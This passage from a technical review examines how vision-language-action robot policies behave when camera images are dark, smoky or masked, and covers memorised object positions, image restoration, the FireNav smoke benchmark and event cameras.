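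Real policies do learn positions this way. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle from a simulated task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. The arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed the gripper on air. When they moved target objects, the arm tended to go to the old position. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4.

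The standard LIBERO tasks do little to discourage this. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test scenes are the training scenes with the objects' starting positions slightly shifted, so a policy can score above 90% by memorizing the training scenes.

Learning to find an object anywhere also takes far more data. *ManiBox* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 50 to 600 recorded movements may be enough to learn to grasp at one fixed point. A policy needed roughly 40 times as many to grasp anywhere in a 41 by 30 by 28 cm space. These figures come largely from simulation and from a policy that received the outlines of objects instead of whole images, so the ratio may differ for a VLA. But with a few hundred demonstrations per task, it is easier for a policy to memorise an object's usual places than to learn to find it anywhere.

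The cup example's 58% success rate for a sampler assumes that the policy reproduces the exact proportions in its demonstrations when the image goes black. Training doesn't guarantee this for a real policy, because black images are out of distribution. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a test in which a model received two different instructions, with and without images. With its usual images, the model produced clearly separate paths for the two instructions. Without images, the paths scattered and were hardly separated by instruction.

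Fei and colleagues found near-zero success with every camera black, which also suggests that the policies weren't simply going to the usual places. If they had been, some of them should have found the objects there. But they may have reached the right area and then failed at the grasp, which requires more precision. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of where the gripper went could. For now, the safest assumption is that a policy goes to the familiar place when it can't see the object but can still see the rest of the scene, and becomes much less predictable when it can't see anything.

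### What *LIBERO-VPro* found

*LIBERO-VPro* gives the most direct evidence of how policies act when they can't see part of the scene. It compares three VLAs with three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers ran about 196,000 simulated episodes across 40 tasks, altering the camera images in 96 ways. They also ran 200 trials on a real Franka arm with π0.5 and the world-action model LaWAM.

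| Policy | Normal | Target object masked | Gripper or contact area masked | One camera view removed | One camera's images stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 91.3% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 71.6% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.4% | 47.5% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 93.4% | 69.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 84.7% | 70.4% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
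| LaWAM | 98.5% | 93.4% | 69.1% | 18.0% | 16.6% |

Each figure is an average over several settings. The masks on the target covered between a quarter and all of it, on four different schedules, so the object was often partly visible. For the fourth column, the researchers separately hid the gripper, the area where it touches the object and the area where the object is to be put down. Hiding the gripper did the most harm in all six policies. Darkness hides both the hand and the object, and the policies evidently use the image to follow both, even though the joint sensors already measure where the hand is.

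The averages for a missing view also don't show that policies depend on different cameras. π0.5 still succeeded in 43% of episodes with only its wrist camera, but in 2% with only the outside camera. LaWAM succeeded in 1% with only the wrist camera and 35% with only the outside camera. Dirt or smoke on the lens of the same camera can therefore disable one robot and leave another partly working.

The timing of the loss matters too. Briefly blacking out the images or filling them with noise did relatively little harm while the gripper was closing on the object. It did more harm while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or preparing to put it down, although the size of the effect varied between policies.

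### Why success with a hidden target is a warning

π0.5 lost fewer than four points when masks covered the target, which could pass for robustness to poor visibility. Another test in *LIBERO-VPro* contradicts this reading. The researchers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, with every camera working and both objects in view. π0.5 fell to 22%, and OpenVLA-OFT to 4%. A distractor of the same colour or shape as the target did much less harm, with π0.5 above 90% in both cases. Records of what the gripper touched show that it often went to the object in the familiar place and never touched the target.

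Hiding the target lowered the policy's score only a little, while moving it in plain view lowered the score a lot. A policy that used the image to locate the target should have shown the opposite pattern. A high score with a hidden target therefore suggests that the movement did not depend much on the target's image. The arm succeeded because the object was where it had been in the demonstrations.

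On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded in one of ten trials at picking and placing a target object when another object stood in the target's usual place, and in none of ten at moving an object across the table. LaWAM failed in all 20 trials. The samples are small, but the results agree with the simulation. In its one success, π0.5 found the displaced target, so it does not ignore the image entirely.

The masking result has its own weakness, because a patch that covers an object exactly can reveal where the object is. When an object appeared in only one of the two simulated camera views, π0.5's success rate fell to 57%. On the real arm, hiding the target from the outside camera but not the wrist camera cut its success rate from 100% to 30% in one task and to 0% in the other. So policies are probably less tolerant of a missing object than the 93.4% figure suggests. The displaced-target test does not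 have this problem and is stronger evidence for a learned spatial prior.

A robot can succeed in a trial without seeing well enough to move safely. Suppose a factory tests its robot in thin smoke with every part in its usual tray, and the robot does well. The factory still doesn't know whether the robot located the parts or repeated a familiar path. If a worker later reaches into the tray, the same movement can hit the worker's hand.

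### The chunk runs without correction

Suppose a chunk contains 40 movements and the arm carries out 30 a second. The chunk lasts 1.33 seconds, and at a speed of 10 cm/s the gripper covers

10 cm/s × 1.33 s ≈ 13 cm

before a new image can affect its path. From the centre of the table, either cup position is only 10 cm away. The arm can thus complete the whole reach to the wrong side, and start to close the gripper, within one chunk.

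Executing only the first eight movements would shorten this distance to under 3 cm. That helps if the next image shows something useful, such as a hand that has come out of the smoke. But in complete darkness the next image is as black as the last, and the policy produces another chunk from it.

Shorter intervals between images do not always help, even in good conditions. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies, each on 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. The two episodes in a pair were identical until the gripper came near its target, when something such as the lighting, the camera's position or the target's position changed in one of them. The change lowered success rates by 11 to 26 percentage points. In the six policies whose movements were recorded in detail, the arm carried out an average of two to seven movements from the old chunk after the change before the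 policy received a new image.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how often four of the policies received an image. At every setting, the success rate was at least 11 percentage points lower with a change than without one. One policy, X-VLA, did better after a change when it received fewer images. It succeeded in 11% of episodes with a new image every two movements and in 39% with one every 16. Outdated movements are therefore only part of the problem, because a policy also has to respond correctly to the new image.

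Sudden lighting changes were usually among the milder disturbances in this benchmark, while moving the target was the most harmful for 11 of the 14 policies. Camera noise affected some policies far more than others. It cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%, so a grainy image can be nearly as bad for a policy as no image.

### Errors grow in unfamiliar positions

After a wrong reach, the gripper is closed and empty on the left side of the table. In the demonstrations, a closed gripper there nearly always held a cup. The joint readings are almost the same as in a successful grasp, and nothing in the camera image shows that the gripper is empty, so the policy will probably move as if carrying the cup to its destination. A policy that instead reached to 4 cm left of the centre has little to imitate, because few demonstrations had the gripper low over the table there.

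The joint angles can also reinforce an arbitrary first choice. Once the arm has started to move left, its posture resembles the 70% of demonstrations in which the cup was on the left and no longer resembles the others. Given that posture, the demonstrations make continuing left the most likely movement, although there is no new information about the cup.

Soh and Lim describe the growth of errors with a product. If γ is the highest probability of making progress at any step, the probability of completing a task of *T* steps is at most

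γ^*T*.

With 20 steps and a γ of 0.99, the upper limit is 82%. If poor images lower γ to 0.9, the limit falls to 12%. A real policy can do much worse, because the calculation accounts for how the steps affect one another only through the best case at each step.

The type of action head affects how the errors look. In the peg task, Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, which always gives the same output for a given observation, approached smoothly and then repeated similar failed attempts. π0 and π0.5, which sample their actions, drifted because successive movements were in inconsistent directions. An arm that repeats failed attempts may keep pushing against the same obstacle, while one that drifts may move into places nobody expected it to reach.

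*LIBERO-VPro* tests how far a policy can get without seeing. LingBot-VA, which generates images of what it predicts the cameras will record, received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97% to 54%, and from 98% to 22% on the suite with the longest tasks. This is better than policies do with black frames, probably because the first image showed where the objects were. Predicted images could help a robot that loses its view halfway through a task, but they cannot include a person who arrives after the lights go out.

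The timing of the loss also matters. In *LIBERO-MAX*, X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of episodes when the camera was shifted from the start, and in 12.4% when it was shifted as the gripper neared the target. π0.5 succeeded in 51% and 55%, respectively. A robot may likewise be more likely to finish if the light fails after it has covered most of the distance with good images, though these tests shifted the camera rather than darkening its view.

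### What "hallucination" captures and what it blurs

Researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" from work on language models, where it refers to fluent statements without a basis in fact. The word suits robots in that an arm reaching for a cup that is not there moves as smoothly as one reaching for a real cup, so an observer cannot detect the error from the quality of the motion.

The word "hallucination" has several meanings in robotics. Zhou and colleagues apply it to grasping at a removed object and to reaching for a remembered position. *STAR* (2026) uses it for weak visual grounding, as when a policy acts on the wrong object. Soh and Lim define an "action hallucination" as a movement that breaks physical laws or constraints, such as one that would pass through a solid obstacle, and a "plan hallucination" as a sequence of movements that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal.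 Neither of their definitions mentions what the sensors recorded.

The sense used here, by contrast, depends on whether the sensor data support the movement. The cup example shows how much these meanings can differ.

| Case | Supported by the sensor data | Physically possible | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark, the arm reaches left and the cup is there | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the dark, the arm reaches left and the cup is on the right | No | Yes | No |
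| In good light, the arm misses a visible cup by 4 cm | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the dark, the arm reaches left and a wall is in the way | No | No | No |

In the first case, the reach is a hallucinated action even though it succeeds. It raises the policy's success rate, and Soh and Lim's definitions would not cover it. For safety, it belongs with the second and fourth cases, because the policy produced the same movement from the same black image and only what was on the table differed.

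The word also suggests that the policy has an inner image of a cup that is not there, which none of these experiments establishes. A policy may output a familiar movement without representing a cup at all, or it may represent one in the wrong place. The arm behaves the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better features could correct a wrong position, while a policy that hardly uses the features needs different training.

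### Telling a hallucinated action from imprecision

Soh and Lim's definition of action hallucination also includes small errors, such as a movement that is one millimetre off when a plug has to enter a socket with a tolerance of half a millimetre. This makes sense in their mathematics, but it groups together two faults that need different responses. An imprecise robot needs a more accurate camera or a gripper that tolerates small errors, while a robot that reaches for absent objects may need to stop.

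Moving the object can separate the two faults. Place the cup at many positions *x*, record the point *e* that the gripper reaches, and fit a straight line:

*e* = *a* + *bx*.

If *b* is close to 1, the reach follows the cup, and any scatter around the line is imprecision. If *b* is close to 0, the reach does not depend on the cup's position. In the example, an imprecise arm might miss the cup by 2 cm in any direction, while an arm that follows its prior either lands almost exactly on the cup or misses it by 20 cm. The test should include positions that were rare in the demonstrations, because both arms reach the same place when the cup is in a usual position.

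Repeating the test at several light levels would show how the dependence on the cup weakens as the image darkens. In complete darkness, *b* must be zero for any policy that relies on cameras, so the useful result is the light level at which *b* begins to fall. If the cup is mostly in its usual place, *b* can fall well before the success rate does.

Removing the object is a quicker check. If the arm still descends and closes its gripper on an empty, well-lit table, imprecision cannot explain the movement, because there is no target to miss. Contact records help when other objects are present. A gripper that stops just short of the target probably has an accuracy problem. If it repeatedly picks up whatever stands in the target's old place, the policy is following its prior. These checks are less conclusive for a single accident, because investigators have only one movement and cannot rerun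 the scene. They can still compare where the gripper went with the positions in the demonstrations, if someone has kept the training data.

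## Restoring smoky and dark images before the policy uses them

The easiest remedy for poor visibility is to clean the camera image and leave the policy unchanged, because this requires no new sensor, new demonstrations or retraining of a large model. It can work if the dark or smoky image still contains faint information that the policy cannot use without cleaning, but it cannot recover information that the original image lacks, however clear the cleaned image looks.

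### What automatic exposure already does

Many cameras automatically lengthen the exposure or raise the gain when the light falls. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested how much this matters on a small, low-cost arm. Four policies, among them π0.5, learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball into a basket. Each then made ten attempts at about 520 lux and ten at about 45 lux. Together they succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

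The room was 11.5 times darker, but the front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19%. Both cameras had automatic exposure, which probably explains why the images darkened so much less than the room. The policies were barely tested on dark images, so the experiment doesn't show that they work with them. It is also too small to rule out a drop of ten percentage points.

Still, given this result, some failures in dim rooms look avoidable, such as those Zhai and colleagues saw with fixed camera settings. Automatic exposure stops helping once the camera reaches its longest exposure and highest gain, and any further improvement has to come from software.

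### How low-light enhancement works

The simplest methods apply one curve to every pixel. Gamma correction, for example, turns a pixel value *x* into

255 · (*x*/255)^(1/γ).

Gamma correction with γ = 2.2 raises a pixel value of 4 to 39 and a value of 6 to 46. An edge of two grey levels grows to about eight, which a vision encoder can detect more easily. But random noise of one level also grows to about four, and a pixel at 0 stays at 0. Histogram equalisation spreads the pixel values over the whole range. Retinex methods estimate how much light falls on each part of the scene and divide the image by that estimate, which magnifies noise most in the darkest parts.

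Neural networks can restore these images better because they learn what edges and surfaces usually look like. They can also combine several frames, which partly cancels random noise. Both advantages require the pixels to contain some trace of the object.

### How smoke removal works

Smoke removal tries to reverse the scattering model. Given the transmission *t* and the airlight *A*, the clear-air brightness *J* follows from the recorded brightness *I*:

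*J* = (*I* − *A*(1 − *t*)) / *t*.

For the bottle seen through 3 m of smoke, *t* is 0.05, so the formula multiplies small differences by 20. The contrast between bottle and table rises from about 7 grey levels to its original 150, but noise of 3 levels also grows to 60. Errors in the airlight, *A*, distort the image even more. If the software sets *A* five levels too high, the restored bottle comes out about 95 levels too dark. At half a metre, the same error darkens the bottle by only 3 levels.

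A real robot has to estimate both *t* and *A* from the image. A patch of thick smoke and a pale wall can have the same colour, so the software may remove part of the wall or leave the smoke. Neural networks for smoke removal often skip the formula and output the clear image directly, but they can also confuse smoke with a pale surface.

### Erased and invented objects

Many enhancement networks learn by minimising the difference between each output pixel and the matching pixel in a well-lit photograph. When the input is ambiguous, this training favours a blend of the possible images, much as squared error favours a blend of the possible movements. If the dark image leaves a 70% chance that the cup is on the left and a 30% chance that it is on the right, the output with the smallest expected error shows a faint cup in each place. Where the network cannot distinguish an edge from noise, a smooth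 surface has the smallest expected error, so a real edge may vanish. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, criticise such networks for removing the faint edges that detection software needs.

Generative networks avoid the blend by producing one convincing picture, which may show a sharp cup on the left when the real cup is on the right. This can be more dangerous than a black frame because the picture no longer shows any sign of poor visibility.

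Xu and colleagues use a generative network with four billion parameters to relight dark images. On a standard set of dark photographs, an object detector scored 87.1% with their images, compared with 76.6% for the best earlier enhancement method. The score combines how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its outline overlaps the true one by half, which is far too loose a standard for guiding a gripper. The researchers also trained the detector on relit images, so a robot with an existing detector might gain less.

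One system relights images only when the object detector's highest confidence score falls below 0.3, and stops when that score rises above 0.5. This saves computing time, and in a driving simulator the car completed every lap. The rule could fail on a cluttered table, though, because one clearly visible object would keep the score high, and the system would not relight the image even if another object were hidden.

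### Restored images in manipulation tests

*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging test on a real arm. A camera's built-in processor normally turns the sensor's raw measurements into a colour image and discards some detail. RawVLA replaces this processor. It merges six successive frames to reduce noise, then chooses a brightness, a colour correction and a contrast curve for the whole image. It has no component that generates new image content, so it can't add an object, such as a cup, that isn't there.

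The network has fewer than a million adjustable parameters. During training, the researchers kept the policy fixed and adjusted RawVLA to bring the policy's movements closer to the demonstrator's. They also penalised images that were too dark or had implausible colours. In simulation, training on the movements alone left success in low light at 0%, probably because near-black images gave the network too little to learn from at first.

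The real-world test used two robot arms and a π0.5 policy trained only in normal light. Dividing the raw measurements by 64 and adding noise produced artificial low-light examples, but the test itself took place in a dark room. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. DarkISP is an earlier neural network for processing dark raw images.

| Task | Standard processing, normal light | Standard processing, low light | DarkISP, low light | RawVLA, low light |
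|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put three objects in a bowl | 96% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| Put a block in a drawer | 92% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Put flowers in a vase | 72% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Stack blocks and cover them | 46% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 76.5% | 0% | 11% | 66.5% |

In normal light, where the average was 75%, RawVLA hardly affected performance, but DarkISP lowered the average to 50%, so a restoration method can make a robot perform worse when the light is good. The standard processing used the same fixed settings in normal light and darkness, so RawVLA's advantage might be smaller against a camera with good automatic exposure.

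With standard processing in low light, the images were nearly black and the arms did not start to move. This is one example of how a policy behaves without any view, which remains an open question in general. With RawVLA, the arms moved but failed in about a third of the trials, so restoring images may make a robot more useful while also giving it more chances to hit something.

In simulation, the method raised π0.5's success rate in extreme darkness from 4% to 39%, still far below the 96% in normal light. It barely helped two world-action models, whose success rates stayed below 1% in both low-light settings.

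Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the network on simulated haze that replaced 95% of each image with uniform pale grey. π0 still succeeded in 66.5% of trials with the hazy images, and in 88.4% with the restored images. On the longest tasks, restoration turned 230 failures into successes and 22 successes into failures.

This haze was much easier to remove than real smoke. It had the same strength at every pixel and in every frame, with no added noise, and the network had trained on exactly that strength. The haze reduced the original 256 brightness levels to about 14 but kept their order, so one fixed curve could undo most of the change.

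A more ambitious approach is to fill in missing parts of the image. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network to repair simulated camera faults before the image reaches the policy. Restoration raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 87% with black lines over half the image, and from 65% to 89% with a black square over the centre.

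The second result is a concern for robots that must find displaced objects. The network had learned from successful runs of the same ten tasks, so it could fill the square with what had usually been there. In effect, it has its own learned spatial prior. If someone moved the object behind the square, the network might draw it in its old place, and the policy would reach there.

Restoration also lowered success rates in some conditions. Under random noise, the fault most similar to darkness, π0.5's success rate fell from 87% to 79%. On undamaged images, restoration lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, from 43% to 33%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching restoration on only when the system detects a fault, but performance would then depend partly on how well the detector works.

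### FireVLN-Bench: clean and smoky versions of the same scene

The manipulation tests above count successes but give no collision rates. FireVLN-Bench, a benchmark for robots in burning buildings, measures collisions too, but it tests navigation, entirely in simulation. *FireNav* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the benchmark from 60 indoor scenes, including homes, shops, restaurants and museums. Each scene has four layouts of fires, trapped people and obstacles. The robot receives an instruction in words and has to find its way to the goal.

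For each recorded camera position, the simulator renders one image with smoke, poor light, glare, sensor noise and motion blur, and another without these disturbances but with the fire, the people and every object in the same place. Any difference between a robot's predictions for the two images must therefore come from the degraded view. Once the robot starts to move on its own, its paths under the two conditions can diverge, so full episodes share only their starting conditions, task and schedule of smoke.

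The benchmark has two tracks. One simulates continuous movement, and the other adds the dynamics of the robot's body, so the robot can slip, fall or get stuck. The main test uses 12 scenes not seen in training, with 1,200 episodes in each track. In the track with robot dynamics, degradation cut the success rate from 54.1% to 26.8%. Collisions rose from 10.3% to 33.2% of episodes, and false stops, in which the robot halts as if it had arrived, rose from 3.2% to 13.5%. The share of episodes in which the robot got stuck rose from 6.3% to 16.2%.

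Ding and colleagues tested eight restoration networks as front ends, which clean each image before an unchanged navigation model receives it. They also trained adapters, small additions to the navigation model, on degraded or restored images. The table compares three of the front ends with the other methods in the track with robot dynamics.

| Method | Success | Collisions | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
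| Clean images | 54.1% | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| Degraded images | 26.8% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| AdaIR front end | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12.7% |
| MoCE-IR-S front end | 34.8% | 22.5% | 9.0% |
| BiLaLoRA front end | 35.6% | 23.2% | 9.3% |
| Adapter, degraded images | 35.3% | 21.8% | 7.7% |
| Adapter, restored images | 37.3% | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| FireNav | 41.6% | 16.9% | 5.0% |

Every front end helped, but even the best one recovered only about a third of the lost success. Image quality did not reliably predict how much a front end would help. A restoration network called R2R-Compos raised the robot's success to 34.5%, even though its images were less similar to the clean originals, by the usual measures, than the smoky images were. All eight front ends also made the predicted path slightly less accurate on clean images.

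### How FireNav decides when to use a restored image

FireNav keeps the original image as input to the navigation model and adds features from a restoration network. The model's own encoder turns the smoky image into tokens *V*, as it would without FireNav. The restoration network processes the same image, and FireNav uses its internal features rather than the finished image. Each original token then retrieves the restored features relevant to it.

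Two learned gates control how much of this evidence enters the model. One sets a weight between 0 and 1 for the whole image, and the other sets a weight for each token, so a doorway hidden by smoke might get a high weight and a clearly visible floor a low one. The weighted evidence gives a proposed change Δ to the tokens.

The gate for the whole image learns from a comparison on recorded episodes. The navigation model predicts its next five waypoints, the points it intends to pass through, once without the restored evidence and once with it. Each prediction gets an error score *L* that compares its positions, headings and signs of arrival with those of an expert path. The usefulness of the evidence is

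*u* = *L*(without) − *L*(with).

If restoration reveals a doorway and the error falls from 0.8 to 0.6, *u* is 0.2 and the gate learns to open. If restoration adds a doorway that isn't there and the error rises from 0.8 to 1.1, *u* is −0.3 and the gate learns to close. Training ignores differences close to zero. A real mission has no expert path to compare against, so the gate has to predict whether the restored evidence will help from the image, the task and the robot's recent progress. Its predictions may be poor in smoke that differs from the training examples.

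The last step limits the size of the change. With ‖·‖ for the overall magnitude of a set of tokens and ρ for the chosen limit, FireNav adds

*E* = Δ · min(1, ρ‖*V*‖ / ‖Δ‖)

to the original tokens. If Δ is too large, the formula shrinks it until its magnitude is ρ times that of *V*.

This bound applies to features and does not make the movements safe, as Ding and colleagues state. It also covers the image as a whole rather than each token. If an image has 256 tokens, each of magnitude 1, their combined magnitude is √256 = 16. A limit of 10% then allows a total change of 1.6, all of which could fall on the single token that shows an obstacle. Even a small change to every token could switch the chosen path from one side of a table to the other.

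Removing FireNav's gates, so that restored evidence is added to every image, lowered the success rate from 41.6% to 36.1% of episodes. On clean images, this always-on variant succeeded in 50.4% of episodes, compared with 52.8% for FireNav and 54.1% for the unmodified model. Restored evidence therefore helps on average but sometimes misleads the robot, and the gates block some of the misleading evidence.

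FireNav still succeeded in 37.8% of episodes when its trained restoration network was replaced with one whose parameters were random and the rest of the system was trained as before. Most of its gain over the unmodified model may therefore come from training the added parts on smoky scenes, with learned restoration contributing about four percentage points.

FireNav's collision rate in smoke was 16.9%, half that of the unaided robot but well above the 10.3% with clean images. Its predicted waypoints were on average 0.504 m from the expert's, the same as the unmodified model's with clean images, but its success rate was 12.5 points lower. A few large errors at doorways or obstacles could explain this gap. A robot arm has much less room for error, since a reach that is half a metre off misses the object.

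### Training on dark, noisy or smoky images

Developers can train the policy to cope with degraded images instead of cleaning them first. In FireVLN-Bench, an adapter trained on degraded images did about as well as the best front end, with slightly fewer collisions. The adapter added 8 ms to each update, compared with 74 ms for that front end.

For manipulation, developers can create such images from demonstrations they already have. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) adds artificially relit copies to 200 original demonstrations, and its tests on a real arm include dim light. *RoHIL* (2026) continues training a policy for delicate tasks, such as inserting a memory module, without moving the robot again.

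Varied lighting in training does not prepare a policy for every condition. Liu and colleagues trained two policies in simulated scenes with random lighting, textures and clutter. This made the policies moderately more robust, but both still failed in very dark and very bright images.

Training on images with no usable evidence could strengthen a policy's habit of moving when it cannot see. If developers blacken an image but keep the recorded movement, the policy can at best learn where the cup usually was. It will then reach there more reliably in the dark, even if a person's hand is in the way. Developers could pair such images with a command to stop, but they would have to decide how faint the evidence must be before the robot should stop.

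Training a policy on degraded images can also reduce its performance on clean ones. When Ding and colleagues removed the part of training that preserves FireNav's behaviour on clean images, its success rate rose from 41.6% to 42.8% in smoke but fell from 52.8% to 48.6% with clean images.

### Simulating smoke and heat

Training robots for fires requires realistic smoky images, and setting buildings alight to collect them is dangerous and expensive. *Fire as a Service* (Wagner, Rao and colleagues, 2026) connects existing robot simulators to a separate fire simulation. The robot simulator sends the camera's position, a colour image and a depth image. The fire simulation calculates how flames and smoke spread around the scene's fixed objects, draws them from the camera's viewpoint and returns the combined image. It uses the depth image to make walls hide the smoke behind them and smoke hide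 objects farther away. This exchange takes 112 ms on average, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, so the smoke in its images can be slightly out of date.

The system also calculates the heat that reaches the robot. If *q*(*t*) is the radiation arriving per square metre at time *t*, the total dose over a journey of length *T* is

*D* = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*.

In a scene with three fires, the shortest path was 11.3 m long and gave a dose of 107 kJ per square metre. A 16.9 m detour halved the dose to 52, while a 29 m route lowered it only to 49.

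Wagner and colleagues also trained a small policy on 20 demonstrations of walking around a fire. The policy received readings from four heat sensors and the distance to the goal, but no images. It avoided the fire, though it turned later than the human operator because it had to wait for the heat to rise. The experiment shows that the simulator can supply useful heat data, but it did not test whether the simulator's smoky images can train a policy that relies on cameras.

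The fire simulation's temperatures agreed well with real fires in earlier validation tests, but the researchers do not compare the smoke images with real footage. The simulator also leaves out heat damage to the robot, including camera failure, and the robot's movement does not disturb the smoke. One demonstration scene shows a kitchen stove on fire, but no robot arm handles anything in it.

### No known test of a manipulation policy in real smoke

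No published paper appears to test a learned manipulation policy in real smoke. The closest experiment is in *RawVLA*, whose simulated haze lacks the depth, drift and noise of real smoke. FireVLN-Bench includes changing smoke but no robot arm. Tests in real corridors and rooms filled with smoke measured sensors or images.

A first test could put a robot arm in a sealed room with a fog machine and an instrument that measures how much light the fog blocks. The researchers would have to move the objects away from their usual places and record every contact as well as every success. Even without the soot and heat of a fire, this test would give the first measurements of where an arm moves when smoke hides its target.

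## Event cameras in near-darkness

The pixels in an event camera signal changes in brightness as they happen instead of collecting light into frames. They still work in rooms where an ordinary camera clips its frames to black, and restoration software can't recover an object from those frames. But an event camera produces almost no signal when both it and the scene are still.

### How a pixel detects change

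Each pixel continuously measures the logarithm of the brightness, log *I*. When this value has risen or fallen by a fixed threshold *C* since the pixel's last event, the pixel sends a new one. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as

log *I*(*t*) − log *I*(*t*₀) = ±*C*,

where *t* is the present and *t*₀ is the time of the pixel's previous event. An event consists of the pixel's position, the time to about a millionth of a second, and the sign of the change.

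Because of the logarithm, the pixel responds to ratios of brightness rather than differences. Suppose *C* is 0.2 (in natural logarithms), so that a pixel sends an event each time the brightness rises by about 22%. As the camera sweeps from a table with a brightness of 50 to a bottle with a brightness of 200, the logarithm rises by 1.39, so the pixel sends six events. If the light falls to a tenth, the values become 5 and 20, but the logarithm still rises by 1.39 and the pixel sends six events. In an ordinary camera with fixed settings, the contrast between bottle and table would shrink from 150 grey levels to 15.

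*Event-based Vision* (2019), a widely used survey, puts the range of brightness that event cameras can handle at 140 decibels, compared with 60 for ordinary cameras. The brightest light an event camera can use is therefore ten million times as bright as the darkest, compared with a thousand times for an ordinary camera. Event cameras also have little motion blur, because they have no exposure time during which an edge can smear.

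Photon noise still makes event cameras unreliable in very weak light. Suppose a pixel sends an event when the brightness changes by about 20%. If it detects only 25 photons while it measures the brightness, the count varies by about that much by chance, so the pixel sends events when nothing in the scene has changed.

### Why the camera usually goes on the wrist

An event camera fixed to the wall would detect a moving arm but not a bottle standing on the table. A camera on the wrist moves with the arm, so the edges of stationary objects cross its pixels and trigger events. However, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that the wrist camera soon loses sight of places the arm has passed. Edges parallel to the camera's movement also trigger few events.

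The signal weakens as the camera slows down. In *Neurosim* (2026), a simulated drone steadied itself after being thrown into a cluttered room. Its own movement was the only source of brightness changes, so the number of events fell sharply as it came to a hover. This complicates safety because a robot that stops when unsure also loses sight of everything that is not moving. It would still detect a person's moving hand but miss one resting on the table. Small movements of the robot's wrist could restore the view if there is room to make them safely.

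Flashing lights can make an event camera produce as much data as an ordinary camera, or more, according to *Event-based vision on FPGAs* (2024).

An event camera does not solve the problem of seeing through thick smoke either. In the earlier example of a bottle and a table seen through smoke, the camera recorded brightnesses of 192 and 101 from half a metre away. Their logarithms differ by 0.64, enough to trigger three events. From 3 m away the values were 181 and 174, and their logarithms differ by only 0.04, so the edge of the bottle would trigger no events. Drifting smoke could also trigger events. The manipulation studies described below all tested darkness, and some also tested blur, but none tested smoke.

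### E-VLA's arm and its demonstrations

E-VLA, from April 2026, is the fullest test of event cameras in manipulation. Zhai and colleagues mounted a DAVIS346 camera on the wrist of an inexpensive SO100 arm. This camera records events and ordinary colour frames through the same lens, so the two line up pixel by pixel. It was the arm's only camera and had a wide-angle lens to keep more of the table in view.

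The researchers steered the arm through 724 demonstrations of three tasks. In 310 it put an object into a cup, in 244 it sorted objects into cups by colour, and in 170 it stacked one cube on another. They placed the objects at random across the workspace so that a policy could not succeed by memorising one position. The demonstrations took place at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux, so every test below 40 lux was darker than any of the training data.

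### Turning events into an image

A pretrained vision encoder takes an image as input, but an event camera outputs a stream of separate events. Zhai and colleagues therefore collect the most recent 2,000 events and draw them as an image. At the average rate they measured, about 87,000 events a second, collecting that many takes around 23 ms. The rate hardly changed as the room became darker.

Collecting events for a fixed time worked less well than collecting a fixed number. A short period contains too few events when the arm moves slowly, and a long one smears the edges when the arm moves fast. When the arm pauses between action chunks, a fixed period may contain hardly any events. Over six light levels from 75 to 20 lux, the average score for putting an object into the cup was 94% with the last 2,000 events and 83% with the best fixed period, 20 ms. Using the last 500 events instead of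 2,000 lowered the average to 68%, and using 4,000 lowered it to 86%.

Keeping the last 2,000 events makes sense during a pause, because the old edges remain correct as long as neither the camera nor the scene moves. But a hand passing in front of the lens could trigger thousands of new events and replace the ones that show the bottle's edges. Zhai and colleagues report no test of such interference.

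They tried two ways of giving the events to the policy. One, the overlay, recolours pixels in the colour image that have recent events, showing whether the brightness there rose or fell. This adds no parameters to the network, and the encoder still receives a single image.

The adapter is a small four-layer network that processes the events separately. Its input is an image of how many events each pixel has sent, regardless of sign. After each adapter layer, its features are merged with those of the image encoder, at encoder layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. The adapter adds no tokens and makes the whole policy less than 3% larger.

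During training, the researchers withheld the colour image half the time, because otherwise the policy could have learned to ignore the events. Withholding it only 20% of the time gave little benefit in the dark, and withholding it 80% of the time made the policy worse in good light.

### What happened as the light fell

The table shows the scores for putting an object into the cup. Each score comes from ten object positions, with half credit for grasping the object but not getting it into the cup, so a single grasp can account for a five-point difference.

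| Input to the policy | 75 lux | 40 lux | 35 lux | 30 lux | 25 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image only | 100% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Enhanced by RetinexNet | 100% | 100% | 85% | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Enhanced by Retinexformer | 100% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 20% | 10% |
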